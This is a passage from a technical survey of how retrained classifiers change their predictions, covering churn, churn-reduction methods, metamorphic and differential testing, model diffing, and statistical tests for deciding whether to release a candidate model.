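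On BACE, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they block a certain enzyme, the average accuracy difference was 1.8 points and churn was 16.1%. So in a typical pair, only the better network was right on about 9% of the molecules, and only the other was right on about 7%. A laboratory that makes whichever molecules its model recommends would notice these changes despite the small difference in accuracy.

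On the unbalanced datasets, predictions changed most often for the rare classes. In one dataset, the liver enzyme CYP2D6 acts on 30% of the molecules. Predictions changed for 25.1% of those molecules and only 8.2% of the rest. More training data helped only a little. On BACE, increasing the training set from 200 to 968 molecules lowered churn from 18.2% to 16.1%, though churn rose and fell in between.

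These figures are probably higher than a routine update would produce, because two bootstrap samples have only about 40% of the original examples in common. A classifier retrained every night on the last 30 days of records keeps nearly all of its data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated updates of different sizes on census, credit and mortgage records. Churn was 0.7% to 2.9% when the incumbent had trained on 95% of the candidate's data, and 4.2% to 5.8% when it had trained on half.

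### Predictive multiplicity

Churn compares two particular models, one of which replaces the other. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but give conflicting predictions for individual inputs. It is close to underspecification, except that the conflicts can be on perfectly ordinary inputs. One measure of it is ambiguity, the share of inputs on which any two models in a set $\mathcal{R}$ of near-equals disagree:

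$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i) \text{ for some } h, h' \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

A lender that never updates its model has no churn, but some of its refusals may still depend on the random seed used in training. Churn can also occur without multiplicity. If spammers change their methods and only one kind of filter fits the new mail, the candidate will differ from the incumbent for a good reason.

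Many of the predictions that change in an update are for inputs on which near-equal models already disagree, so checking for disagreement gives a team some warning of what the next update will change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained a set of near-equal networks on the current model's data and noted the test inputs on which the networks disagreed. Those inputs included 73% to 85% of the ones whose predictions later changed in the small update, and 47% to 68% in the large one. They also conclude that predictions are somewhat more sensitive to changes in the model than to new data. That comparison is shaky, because ambiguity, the share of inputs on which models in the set disagree, can only grow as models are added, while churn always compares just two models.

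Prastalo and Jablonka tested whether only one extra retraining could forecast which predictions would change. They used it to rank test molecules by how unstable their predictions were. The top 30% contained 48% to 83% of all the changes that occurred across ten retrainings.

### People who have learned the old model's errors

People who work with a classifier for a long time learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how updating a classifier affects that knowledge. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser labelled objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the true answer, which earned nothing.

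At first the adviser was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned zero on average. To make money, workers had to discover a pattern in its errors, for instance that it always failed on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, and their earnings improved. For others the adviser began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate adviser, because they had to learn its errors again.

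By this point, accepting everything would have earned a cent per object, so the better adviser was worth more to a newcomer and less to someone with experience. The game was artificial, with a high penalty for misplaced trust and no way for workers to judge the objects themselves. A doctor who knows the patient might catch some of the new errors. Workers' performance also stabilized again after the disruption, so the harm from a single update may be temporary, but a model that changes every month could prevent users from ever fully adjusting.

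### When churn is harmless

Zero churn is a poor target because it rules out positive flips, which are the reason for retraining. Even negative flips may do little harm if positive flips outnumber them, all errors are about equally harmful, and nobody depends on individual answers. For example, if a company uses a classifier only to estimate what share of its mail is complaints, the estimate stays the same when two messages swap labels. Some inputs also have no clear right answer. A spam filter could reasonably put a newsletter that half the staff want in either the inbox or the spam folder, although staff will be annoyed if it moves between them every week.

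Other software can depend on individual answers as much as people do. Krisiloff describes a system that raises an alert if a web address has a malicious score above 0.9, or above 0.5 when the address is also on a blocklist. If retraining gives every .com address a higher score, the number of alerts changes and somebody has to readjust the rules. Whether a given amount of churn matters therefore depends on how the outputs are used. The same 5% could be trivial for the complaints estimate but serious for a lender whose applicants expect consistent treatment.

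### Training on corrected old predictions

Cormier and colleagues reduce churn by changing the labels that the candidate trains on. They write the two classes as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the incumbent's output as a number $f(x)$ whose sign gives its decision. The new label is

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the incumbent was right} \\ \epsilon\, y & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

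With $\alpha = \epsilon = 0.5$, a spam message that the incumbent rated 0.4 gets the label 0.7, and one that it rated −0.4 gets 0.5. Every label keeps the correct sign, but training on these labels pushes the candidate less strongly to depart from the incumbent where the incumbent was right, and less strongly to fix the incumbent's errors.

Across three datasets and three types of model, this method cut churn by 14% to 46%, and the candidate's accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary retraining. It often made improvements easier to confirm. For a support vector machine on Twitter data, the chance that 100 labelled disagreements would show a significant gain rose from 42% to 87%. For a random forest on the same data, that chance fell from 42% to 16%, because the method removed more of the improvement than of the noise.

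Krisiloff tried two related methods on the malware classifier. One kept the incumbent's 1,000 decision trees and trained 100 more on top, partly on the files the incumbent had misclassified. This reduced new errors from 246 to 113 with almost the same accuracy as ordinary retraining, but it only works if the features stay the same. The other method gave less weight to training files that the incumbent had got wrong. New errors fell from 0.12% to 0.09% of files, and accuracy rose slightly, to 99.38%. The rise in accuracy is surprising because retraining should fix the files that this method plays down, but Krisiloff suspects that some of them had the wrong labels.

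### Distillation from the incumbent

In distillation, a model learns from another model's scores as well as from the labels. To keep churn low, the incumbent serves as the teacher, and the candidate's target for each input is $\lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$, where $y$ is now 0 or 1 and $g(x)$ is the incumbent's score. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, this is equivalent to minimising the loss under a limit on how far the scores may move. If $p(x)$ is the true probability, the ideal candidate is

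$$h(x) = \lambda\, p(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g(x)$$

The formula also shows how the incumbent's errors can carry over to the candidate. Suppose a message has an 80% probability of being spam and the incumbent scores it at 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the candidate scores it at 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the message is still delivered.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, distillation did considerably better than Cormier and colleagues' method. Jiang and colleagues object that the older method ignores the incumbent's score whenever it conflicts with a label, even if the case was close. In their version of the method, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other setting at 1, an input that the incumbent correctly scored at 0.6 ends up at 0.48, which reverses the decision. But this particular distortion disappears when both settings are 0.5, as they were in Cormier and colleagues' main experiments.

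Ordinary distillation copies the incumbent's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so several researchers have tried to preserve only the correct ones. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on training examples that the incumbent got right. On records of reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, this at first made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues found the same penalty much less effective on photographs. It lowered negative flips from 6.4% to 5.7% on ImageNet but raised them from 7.8% to 11.1% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures.

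Their own method, focal distillation, penalises the distance $D$ between the two versions' outputs and gives extra weight to examples that the incumbent classified correctly:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i]\big)\, D\big(\text{new}(x_i), \text{old}(x_i)\big)$$

The best weights were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. Without the basic weight $\alpha$ the method hardly worked, apparently because the candidate has to be trained on the incumbent's behaviour on all examples to reproduce it well. The table gives ImageNet results in per cent, from ordinary retraining to focal distillation. The positive flips follow from the error rates.

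| What changed in the update | Negative flips | Positive flips | Candidate's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 6.4 → 2.4 | 6.4 → 2.1 | 30.3 → 30.5 |
| Larger network | 4.9 → 2.9 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 25.9 → 26.5 |
| Twice as many images per class | 4.0 → 2.9 | 8.9 → 6.5 | 23.7 → 24.8 |
| Larger network and more images | 3.6 → 2.4 | 15.1 → 10.2 | 23.8 → 27.9 |

Focal distillation reduced positive flips in every case, although its extra weight is meant to make the new model copy only the old model's correct answers. This does almost no harm when the update changes only the seed, since such an update has no improvement to lose. In the last row, the method prevented negative flips on about 1% of images but lost positive flips on almost 5%. A team would accept that trade-off only if a new error did several times as much harm as an old one.

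### Preserving margins when classes are added

Focal distillation also did poorly when Yan and colleagues increased the number of classes from 500 to 1,000. Negative flips on the original classes fell only from 8.1% to 7.4%. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that adding classes shrinks the margins of the old ones. An input's margin is the network's output for the right class minus its highest output for any other class. When margins are small, a slight move of the boundary is enough to cause a flip.

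Their remedy is to add a constant $k$ to each new class's output during training. With $k = 1.5$, the value for ImageNet, this multiplies a new class's term in the softmax formula by about 4.5. To compensate, the network has to learn larger margins for the old classes. The constant is not added when the network makes real predictions, which leaves the old classes with an advantage.

The head start alone leaves the new classes poorly learned, so Ricci and colleagues also distil from two teachers, the incumbent and a separate network trained normally on all the classes. Negative flips fell from 9.2% to about 6% on ImageNet and from 14.0% to 9.3% on CIFAR-100. In the better of two variants, the overall error rate did not rise. The method requires training an additional network and searching for a good $k$, which was 4 on CIFAR-100.

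### Bagging and twin-bootstrap

Another approach makes training less sensitive to the choice of examples, without using the incumbent model. In bagging, a team trains several networks on different bootstrap samples and averages their predictions, so the peculiarities of any one sample have less effect. Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging five networks reduced churn by 40% to 54% on all nine chemistry datasets with no loss of accuracy. Training takes five times as much compute, and every prediction requires running all five networks.

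Averaging networks that differ only in their random seed did not reliably help in the same chemistry experiments. Yan and colleagues had found a large benefit on ImageNet, where averaging 16 networks in each version cut negative flips from 6.4% to 1.7%. The benefit was probably large because both versions were trained on the same data, so they disagreed only through chance in training, which averaging over seeds reduces. When the candidate had twice as much data as the incumbent, negative flips fell much less, from 4.0% to 2.8%, although those versions also contained fewer networks. Real updates usually bring new data, so the chemistry result is the better guide to them.

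Running many networks takes a lot of computation and is sometimes unnecessary. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one reduced negative flips as much as averaging their predictions.

Prastalo and Jablonka's own proposal, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks, $A$ and $B$, at the same time on different bootstrap samples and penalises them for disagreeing:

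$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_A + \text{loss}_B + \lambda\, D(A, B)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is bagging with two networks. With $\lambda = 300$, it cut churn by a median of 65% compared with a single network, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and took twice the computing. The benefit was uneven, and five-network bagging did much better on the smallest dataset. Unlike bagging, this method also has a penalty weight that must be chosen carefully, because two networks can agree perfectly by both learning nothing. On a pretrained image network, $\lambda = 300$ lowered accuracy by 26 points, and the weight had to be reduced to 10.

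All these reductions apply to pairs of versions trained in the same way. A company that switches to bagging today is replacing a single network, so it should expect less benefit from the first update than from later ones.

### Agreement on inputs that nobody used

Distillation enforces agreement only on the inputs that the team feeds to both versions. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters. It studied phone-based language models that use a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to learn how a user tags films. When the phone's maker replaced the underlying model with a retrained one of the same design, the old adapter still loaded, but 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

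Chen and colleagues then trained a new adapter to match the old personal model's outputs. Matching on descriptions of the user's own films preserved the earlier accuracy in this case and in three larger upgrades. Matching on public descriptions, or on descriptions made up by the new model, recovered much of the accuracy but generally not all of it. They used agreement on held-out inputs to decide when to stop training, because agreement on the training inputs tended to keep improving as training went on.

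Changed predictions are harder to measure and reduce on inputs far from the training data. The candidate with the tilted decision boundary would satisfy most limits on churn within the training data, yet it reversed the decision on the message with enormous attachments. Copying a good model's outputs failed in a similar way in Yang and Park's experiment with city maps. Prastalo and Jablonka also warn that their churn figures do not describe stability on data from a different source.

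Matching needs no labels, so a team can easily add unusual inputs to the distillation set. But the incumbent's predictions on those inputs may be little better than guesses, and the candidate would learn them as if they were correct.

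## Searching for changes that a standard test set misses

A test set of recent inputs can miss a change that is rare or that affects only inputs unlike those in the set. If a retrained spam filter newly misclassifies one message in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no such message. A larger test set would help catch rare changes, but extra mail from the same period would still contain almost no messages unlike those already in the set. Teams therefore need other ways to look for changes before release.

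### Past failures and slices

The easiest method is to keep a file of past failures. Whenever a user reports a misclassified message, the administrator stores it with the correct label and tests every later candidate on the whole file. This catches old faults that return, but it can't reveal new ones. Many of the stored messages are probably borderline, so a candidate is likely to change its decision on more of them than on ordinary mail. If the same messages are also in the training data, a pass may show only that the candidate has memorised them. Keeping some of the reported messages out of training avoids this.

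One failed test is weak evidence against a candidate, and overall accuracy does not show where a problem lies. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates slices of the data, and counts a candidate as failing if it falls below a threshold, such as the old version's result, on any slice. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test messages come from a company's largest supplier. If accuracy on those messages falls from 99% to 84%, the candidate makes 30 more errors on them. But if it also gets 49 more of the other messages right, overall accuracy rises by 0.19 percentage points.

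Somebody has to think of treating the supplier as a slice, or a program has to propose it. *HiBug2* (2025) labels images with attributes such as colour and pose and looks for combinations on which a classifier often fails. Such tools are hard to evaluate because there is no independent record of which slices are real. Slices can also overlap. In the *HiBug2* experiments, repairing one slice improved accuracy on others that shared an attribute with it, so a candidate that gets worse on ten slices may have only one fault.

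Muse and colleagues' method is for language model systems that repair software. It groups test cases that the old version handled in similar ways and with similar success. After an update, it runs a few cases from each group, estimates which groups the new version handles worse, and ranks the groups for further testing. The method found the affected groups sooner than testing the groups in random order, although random order is a weak baseline.

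### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic tests can use distant inputs that nobody has labelled. According to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, three computer scientists in Hong Kong proposed the method in 1998. The tester states a relation between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$, and another that must then hold between the outputs:

$$R_{\text{in}}(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

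Some relations require the output to stay the same, for example when extra spaces appear in a message. Others restrict the direction in which it can change. For example, adding a link to a known malicious domain must never lower the spam score. One relation can generate any number of tests without new labels. In a logistic regression filter, the rule about malicious links holds for every message if the weight of that feature is positive, so the administrator can check it by looking at one number, which isn't possible with a neural network.

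A metamorphic test can reveal the tilted decision boundary from the earlier example if it varies the right feature. If a message has very innocent wording ($x_2 = -2$) and its attachments are made steadily larger, the incumbent never changes its decision, but the candidate switches to spam once $x_1$ exceeds 20. Rewording the message at $x_1 = 50$ would reveal nothing, because ordinary wording no longer affects the candidate's decision there. Somebody also has to decide that attachment size alone should not change the decision, and that judgement could be wrong.

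Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on three language models that newer ones have since surpassed. They ran about 561,000 tests on labelled datasets, so they could compare the metamorphic test results with the labels. In about 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, exposing a fault that the label alone would have missed. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered text. The metamorphic tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers.

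False alarms are also common. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. False alarms most often came from alterations that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these experiments, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

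Running two versions on the same altered inputs removes some of this noise, because both versions receive the same garbled questions. Terragni suggests repeating the tests whenever a model changes and comparing the failure rates.

### Alteron

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that searches for changes in text classifiers that a standard test set misses. The tool applies metamorphic relations to labelled examples, discards altered texts that fail automatic checks, and keeps the remaining pairs of original and altered texts as a fixed test suite. It runs the incumbent on this suite and stores the outputs, then runs each candidate on the same suite and compares the two classifiers' pass rates for each relation. It blocks the release if the pass rate on a relation that the team considers critical has fallen by more than a chosen threshold.

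The tool has ten relations in three families:

| Family | Alterations | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Insert a negation, add an emphasising adverb, replace a full stop with an exclamation mark, capitalise nouns and adjectives | The opposite answer or a stronger one |
| Inference between sentences | Swap a gendered word for one of the same gender, swap it for one of another gender, negate the second sentence | The same answer, or a different one after negation |
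| General | Add spaces, change capitals, add typing errors | The same answer |

Hossain and colleagues tested three successive updates to a BERT-type classifier. They retrained it on the original task data, distilled the result into a smaller model, and then compressed that model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Across five public datasets, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most, and compression caused only one.

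All 16 flags came from the general relations. Six were on MultiNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and none were on a dataset of news articles. The sentiment and inference relations produced no flags, although their pass rates fell by up to 4.8 percentage points.

The clearest case was the retraining step on MultiNLI, which raised accuracy on the original texts from 0.46 to 0.73. Both versions of the classifier got 7,513 texts right. When the tool added spaces to those texts, the share on which the classifier kept its answer fell from 0.69 for the old version to 0.45 for the retrained one, so the retrained version failed on about 1,800 more of them.

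Comparing the versions only on inputs that both classify correctly prevents some improvements from counting as regressions. Suppose the incumbent wrongly delivers a spam message and also delivers a copy with extra spaces. It passes the test because it gives the same answer twice. A candidate that catches the original but misses the copy fails, even though it has corrected one error and made no new ones. When both versions classify the original correctly, every failure of a same-answer relation means that the classifier got the altered copy wrong. The restriction requires labels for the original texts. It also excludes every input that only one version got right, so a team still has to count negative flips separately.

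The result on MultiNLI needs some caution because the incumbent was a poor classifier. The dataset has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. A classifier that gave the same answer to every text would pass every same-answer test, even on the inputs that both versions got right. Some of the incumbent's higher pass rate may have come from responding too little to the text. With only one model for each version, the experiment also can't separate the effect of an update from random variation between training runs.

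### Searching for disagreements

Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and collects the ones on which they disagree. The simplest form uses stored mail, as when measuring churn, and a shadow run does the same with live mail. A more ambitious form searches for new inputs that make the two scores differ as much as possible:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{V}}\ \big|s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x)\big|$$

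Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid inputs, meaning those that could occur in real use. Without this restriction, the search may return meaningless inputs.

Adversarial inputs are a poor substitute for a direct search for inputs on which two models disagree. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images made two models disagree. An attack on one model isn't designed to leave the other's answer unchanged, so both may well make the same mistake.

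*DiffGAN* searches directly for images on which two classifiers disagree. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search starts with many random lists and keeps those whose pictures differ from the ones already found and make the classifiers' outputs diverge. It then combines and alters these lists to produce the next round. The method needs only the classifiers' outputs, so it also works when the two versions have different architectures. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier tool with the same testing budget. Aghababaeyan and colleagues were mainly interested in choosing between separately developed models of similar accuracy. A classifier and its retrained successor may be more alike, which would make disagreements harder to find.

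A person usually has to check the generated images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) separates whether an image could occur in the real world from whether it still has the label of the image it came from. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) applies the same two questions to newer image generators. If a program alters a 4 until it looks like a 9, the image is valid but its old label is wrong. Two versions of the classifier may still disagree about the image, but a tester who trusts the old label will blame the wrong version.

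Generated images on which two classifiers disagree can also suggest where to look for real ones. *DiG-IN* (2023) created images that one classifier assigned to a class with high confidence and another did not. The researchers found apparent weaknesses in an image classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and then searched a large image collection for real pictures of the same kinds, such as arch bridges and spoons on wooden tables. In another comparison, the two classifiers disagreed about an image that contained no object from any of their classes, so both were wrong.

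Once a team has found enough disagreements between the two versions, it can look for a pattern in them. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) trains a third classifier to predict where the two versions differ, and expresses the result as readable rules. For a spam filter, a rule might be that the versions disagree when a message contains "invoice" and has no link. The method assumes that every feature has a known minimum and maximum. If the team takes these from the training data, the rules won't cover attachments larger than any in that data.

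*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a 2026 paper, examined six language model updates on six benchmarks and found that the best predictor of new errors depended on the task. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed did better. These results do not support relying on confidence in general to find new errors when a team can label only a few inputs. Combining several signals rarely improved on the best single one.

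### Choosing distant inputs

When a team tests on ordinary mail, the error rate estimates how often the filter will fail on similar mail. The team can't make such an estimate for distant inputs, because it doesn't know how often each kind will occur. In the two-feature spam filter, the incumbent and the candidate disagree on 2.5% of messages spread evenly over the training square. If the tester instead lets $x_1$ range from −50 to 50 and $x_2$ from −2 to 2, they disagree on 40%. Both figures are correct, but they depend on ranges the tester chose, so neither predicts how often the two filters will disagree in use. Distant disagreements are easy to find in this example, but it is hard to decide which ones matter.

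Teams can choose distant inputs in at least four ways:

| Method | Where the inputs come from | Who supplies the right answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | People work back from a possible harm to inputs that could cause it | The people who described the harm | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | A model of the setting runs under unusual conditions | The simulator, which created the situation | Anything its builders left out |
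| Generated inputs | A program alters or invents inputs | Usually a person | Inputs that the generator cannot produce |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | A program picks out the strangest inputs received so far | A person | Inputs that have not arrived yet |

Hazard analysis is the only one of these methods that starts from consequences. Zhou derives tests from six categories of risk for language model features in regulated software. One category is advice outside the feature's purpose. For example, if an assistant in a clinical research platform should only explain how the software works, testers would ask it questions about diagnosis and treatment, which it should refuse. An administrator of a spam filter might start from the harm of losing a signed contract and test messages with very large scanned attachments, which ordinary test mail may not include.

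Simulation suits classifiers that work in a physical setting, such as one that recognises obstacles for a vehicle. The simulator records where it places each obstacle, so every scene is already correctly labelled. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that simulators can require a lot of computation, which limits how many inputs a team can test. Text is harder to simulate because no physical laws determine what an unusual email will contain.

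A detector finds unfamiliar inputs among those that real users have sent. A simple one uses an internal feature of the classifier, $g(x)$, and measures how far an input lies from the average $\mu$ of the training data, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$d(x) = \frac{|g(x) - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

The detector flags an input when $d(x)$ exceeds a limit, such as 3. Practical detectors combine many features. Rashid and colleagues tested one such detector, a statistical model of a network's features. It failed to flag many of the less extreme unfamiliar images, so an input that passes may still be unfamiliar.

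A detector fitted to the incumbent may need refitting for the candidate, because retraining can change the features it relies on. Suppose the feature $g(x)$ follows a normal distribution on ordinary mail, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the detector flags anything below 0.5 or above 3.5. Retraining might double the feature and halve its weight in the final layer, which leaves every score the same. The feature's mean would then be 4, and the old detector would flag about 69% of ordinary mail. If retraining halved the feature instead, a strange message's value would fall from 6 to 3, and the old detector would not flag it.

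Even a detector that uses only the raw inputs may need refitting, because the new training data can cover inputs that were previously unfamiliar. After refitting, the system may send a different set of messages for human review. The team should therefore compare the old classifier and detector with the new pair, including what each system does with the messages it flags.

### Comparing the versions' internals

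Every test so far can reveal a change only on inputs that somebody runs. Comparing the internals of the two versions might reveal possible changes on other inputs. This is easy for logistic regression. In the two-feature filter, the weight of attachment size moved from 0 to 0.4, so the candidate could treat messages with enormous attachments differently, even if the test data contain no such messages.

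Individual weights in a neural network have no plain meaning, and two networks can behave alike while working differently inside. Older methods express the similarity of two networks' internal values as a single number, which does not show what has changed. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a method that compares networks by particular visual concepts instead. The method cuts images into patches and groups those that produce similar internal values in one network. It then tries to predict the strength of each resulting concept from the other network's internal values. In one comparison, both networks represented a background of sky, but only one clearly represented a blue jay's tail.

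To test whether such a difference matters, they replace the concept's strength in the first network with the value predicted from the second and check whether the classification changes. A related method, from *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) by the same researchers, recovered known differences between image models that existing explanation methods had missed. These are useful checks on the methods, but they do not show how often comparing networks' internals would reveal a harmful change after routine retraining.

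More of the recent work is on language models, where researchers call such comparisons model diffing. One tool is the crosscoder, which describes the internal values of models $A$ and $B$ with one shared list of features. Each feature $i$ has a direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and the relative length of these directions shows which model uses it:

$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

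A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means $A$ uses it and the other model barely does. Crosscoder training favours shared features, so a crosscoder can miss the differences a tester is looking for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserved part of the list for each model. In a simulation with known differences, this method found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

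They then compared real models without specifying what to look for. The method found a feature linked to Chinese Communist Party narratives in Alibaba's Qwen and one linked to claims of American superiority in Meta's Llama. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers in the expected way. A tester who thought of asking political questions could probably have found both differences from the outputs, but the method found them without anyone having to think of the subject first. Large differences between separately trained models are also easier to find than small ones between versions of the same model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough for the subtle changes that fine-tuning can cause. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, the features that such tools extract may not match what the model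 represents.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a model's internal values can reveal more than its outputs, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as teaching the model a false fact. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference between their internal values at the first five words or word pieces, and translated this difference into words. For one model, trained only on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

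Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that had only the models' outputs succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

A better method of comparing outputs might narrow that gap. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 real user requests and had another language model describe and group the differences in their answers. This revealed harmful advice in a model fine-tuned on risky financial tips, a type of model that Minder and colleagues had also studied. It also uncovered undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

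But the same method missed the change in a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the test requests gave this assumption a chance to show, and it never appeared in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

The advantage that Minder and colleagues found also depends on narrow training data. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, although the models had still learned at least some of the false facts. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A spam filter retrained on a month of varied mail is much closer to these cases than to a model fine-tuned on a single subject.

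## Testing whether a candidate is good enough to release

Before replacing its incumbent, a team should freeze the candidate (make no further changes to it) and then test both versions on labelled inputs not used in training or tuning. The results depend partly on which inputs were sampled. A statistical test limits how much of a result could be due to chance in the sampling, and the choice of test determines which version is favoured when the data are unclear.

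### Paired comparison and McNemar's test

Suppose the administrator of a spam filter runs both versions on the same 2,000 labelled messages:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,920 | 20 |
| Incumbent wrong | 28 | 32 |

The incumbent is right on 97.0% of the messages and the candidate on 97.4%. The difference comes entirely from the 28 positive flips and 20 negative flips, and McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those 48 messages. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $c$ positive and $b$ negative flips, the test statistic is

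$$\chi^2 = \frac{(c-b)^2}{c+b} = \frac{(28-20)^2}{48} = 1.33$$

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion here. A fair coin tossed 48 times splits 28 to 20 or more unevenly about 31% of the time, so the data do not show that the candidate is better. A smaller but more lopsided result can be stronger evidence. For example, in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the new method fixes 8 of 20 test cases and breaks 1. A fair coin tossed 9 times would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

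*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a 1998 comparison of methods that favoured McNemar's test over a test that treats the two models' accuracy figures as separate proportions. Pairing the models' results on each input also reduces the number of labels needed, because two models often fail on the same inputs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula for separate samples gave. Planning a paired test with software for unpaired tests is risky, though. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct number of questions is 1,028, but a common shortcut gives 515.

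When a p-value is close to the 5% limit, whether the result is significant can depend on which version of the test is used. Two models on that leaderboard differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The difference was significant by the formula above (p = 4.9%) but not by the exact calculation (p = 5.4%).

It is a serious mistake to treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing got worse. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test has about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference with 500 test cases and nearly an 80% chance with 2,000. A team with 500 cases would usually find no significant difference, whether or not that difference existed.

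### Three release rules

Let $D$ be the candidate's true performance minus the incumbent's, $\hat D$ the measured difference, $\sigma$ its standard error, and $\varepsilon$ the largest decline the team will tolerate. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse. In their example, $D = -0.20$, so the candidate really is worse, while $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.10$, and the measurement error is normally distributed.

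| Rule | Release if | Measured change needed | Chance of releasing this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good point estimate | $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$ | −0.05 or better | 0.067 |
| No detected harm | $\hat D + 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ | −0.21 or better | 0.558 |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$ | +0.11 or better | 0.00083 |

The candidate's decline is four times the tolerance, yet the second rule releases it more than half the time. That rule blocks a release only on strong evidence of harm, so a bad candidate is more likely to pass when the data are poor. With four times as many test cases, the standard error would halve and the chance of release would fall from 56% to about 9%. A team under pressure to ship could therefore make a bad candidate more likely to pass by testing it less. The point-estimate rule looks tolerable here only because the candidate's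 decline is so far beyond the tolerance. If the decline were just beyond the tolerance, the chance of release would be close to one half.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it:

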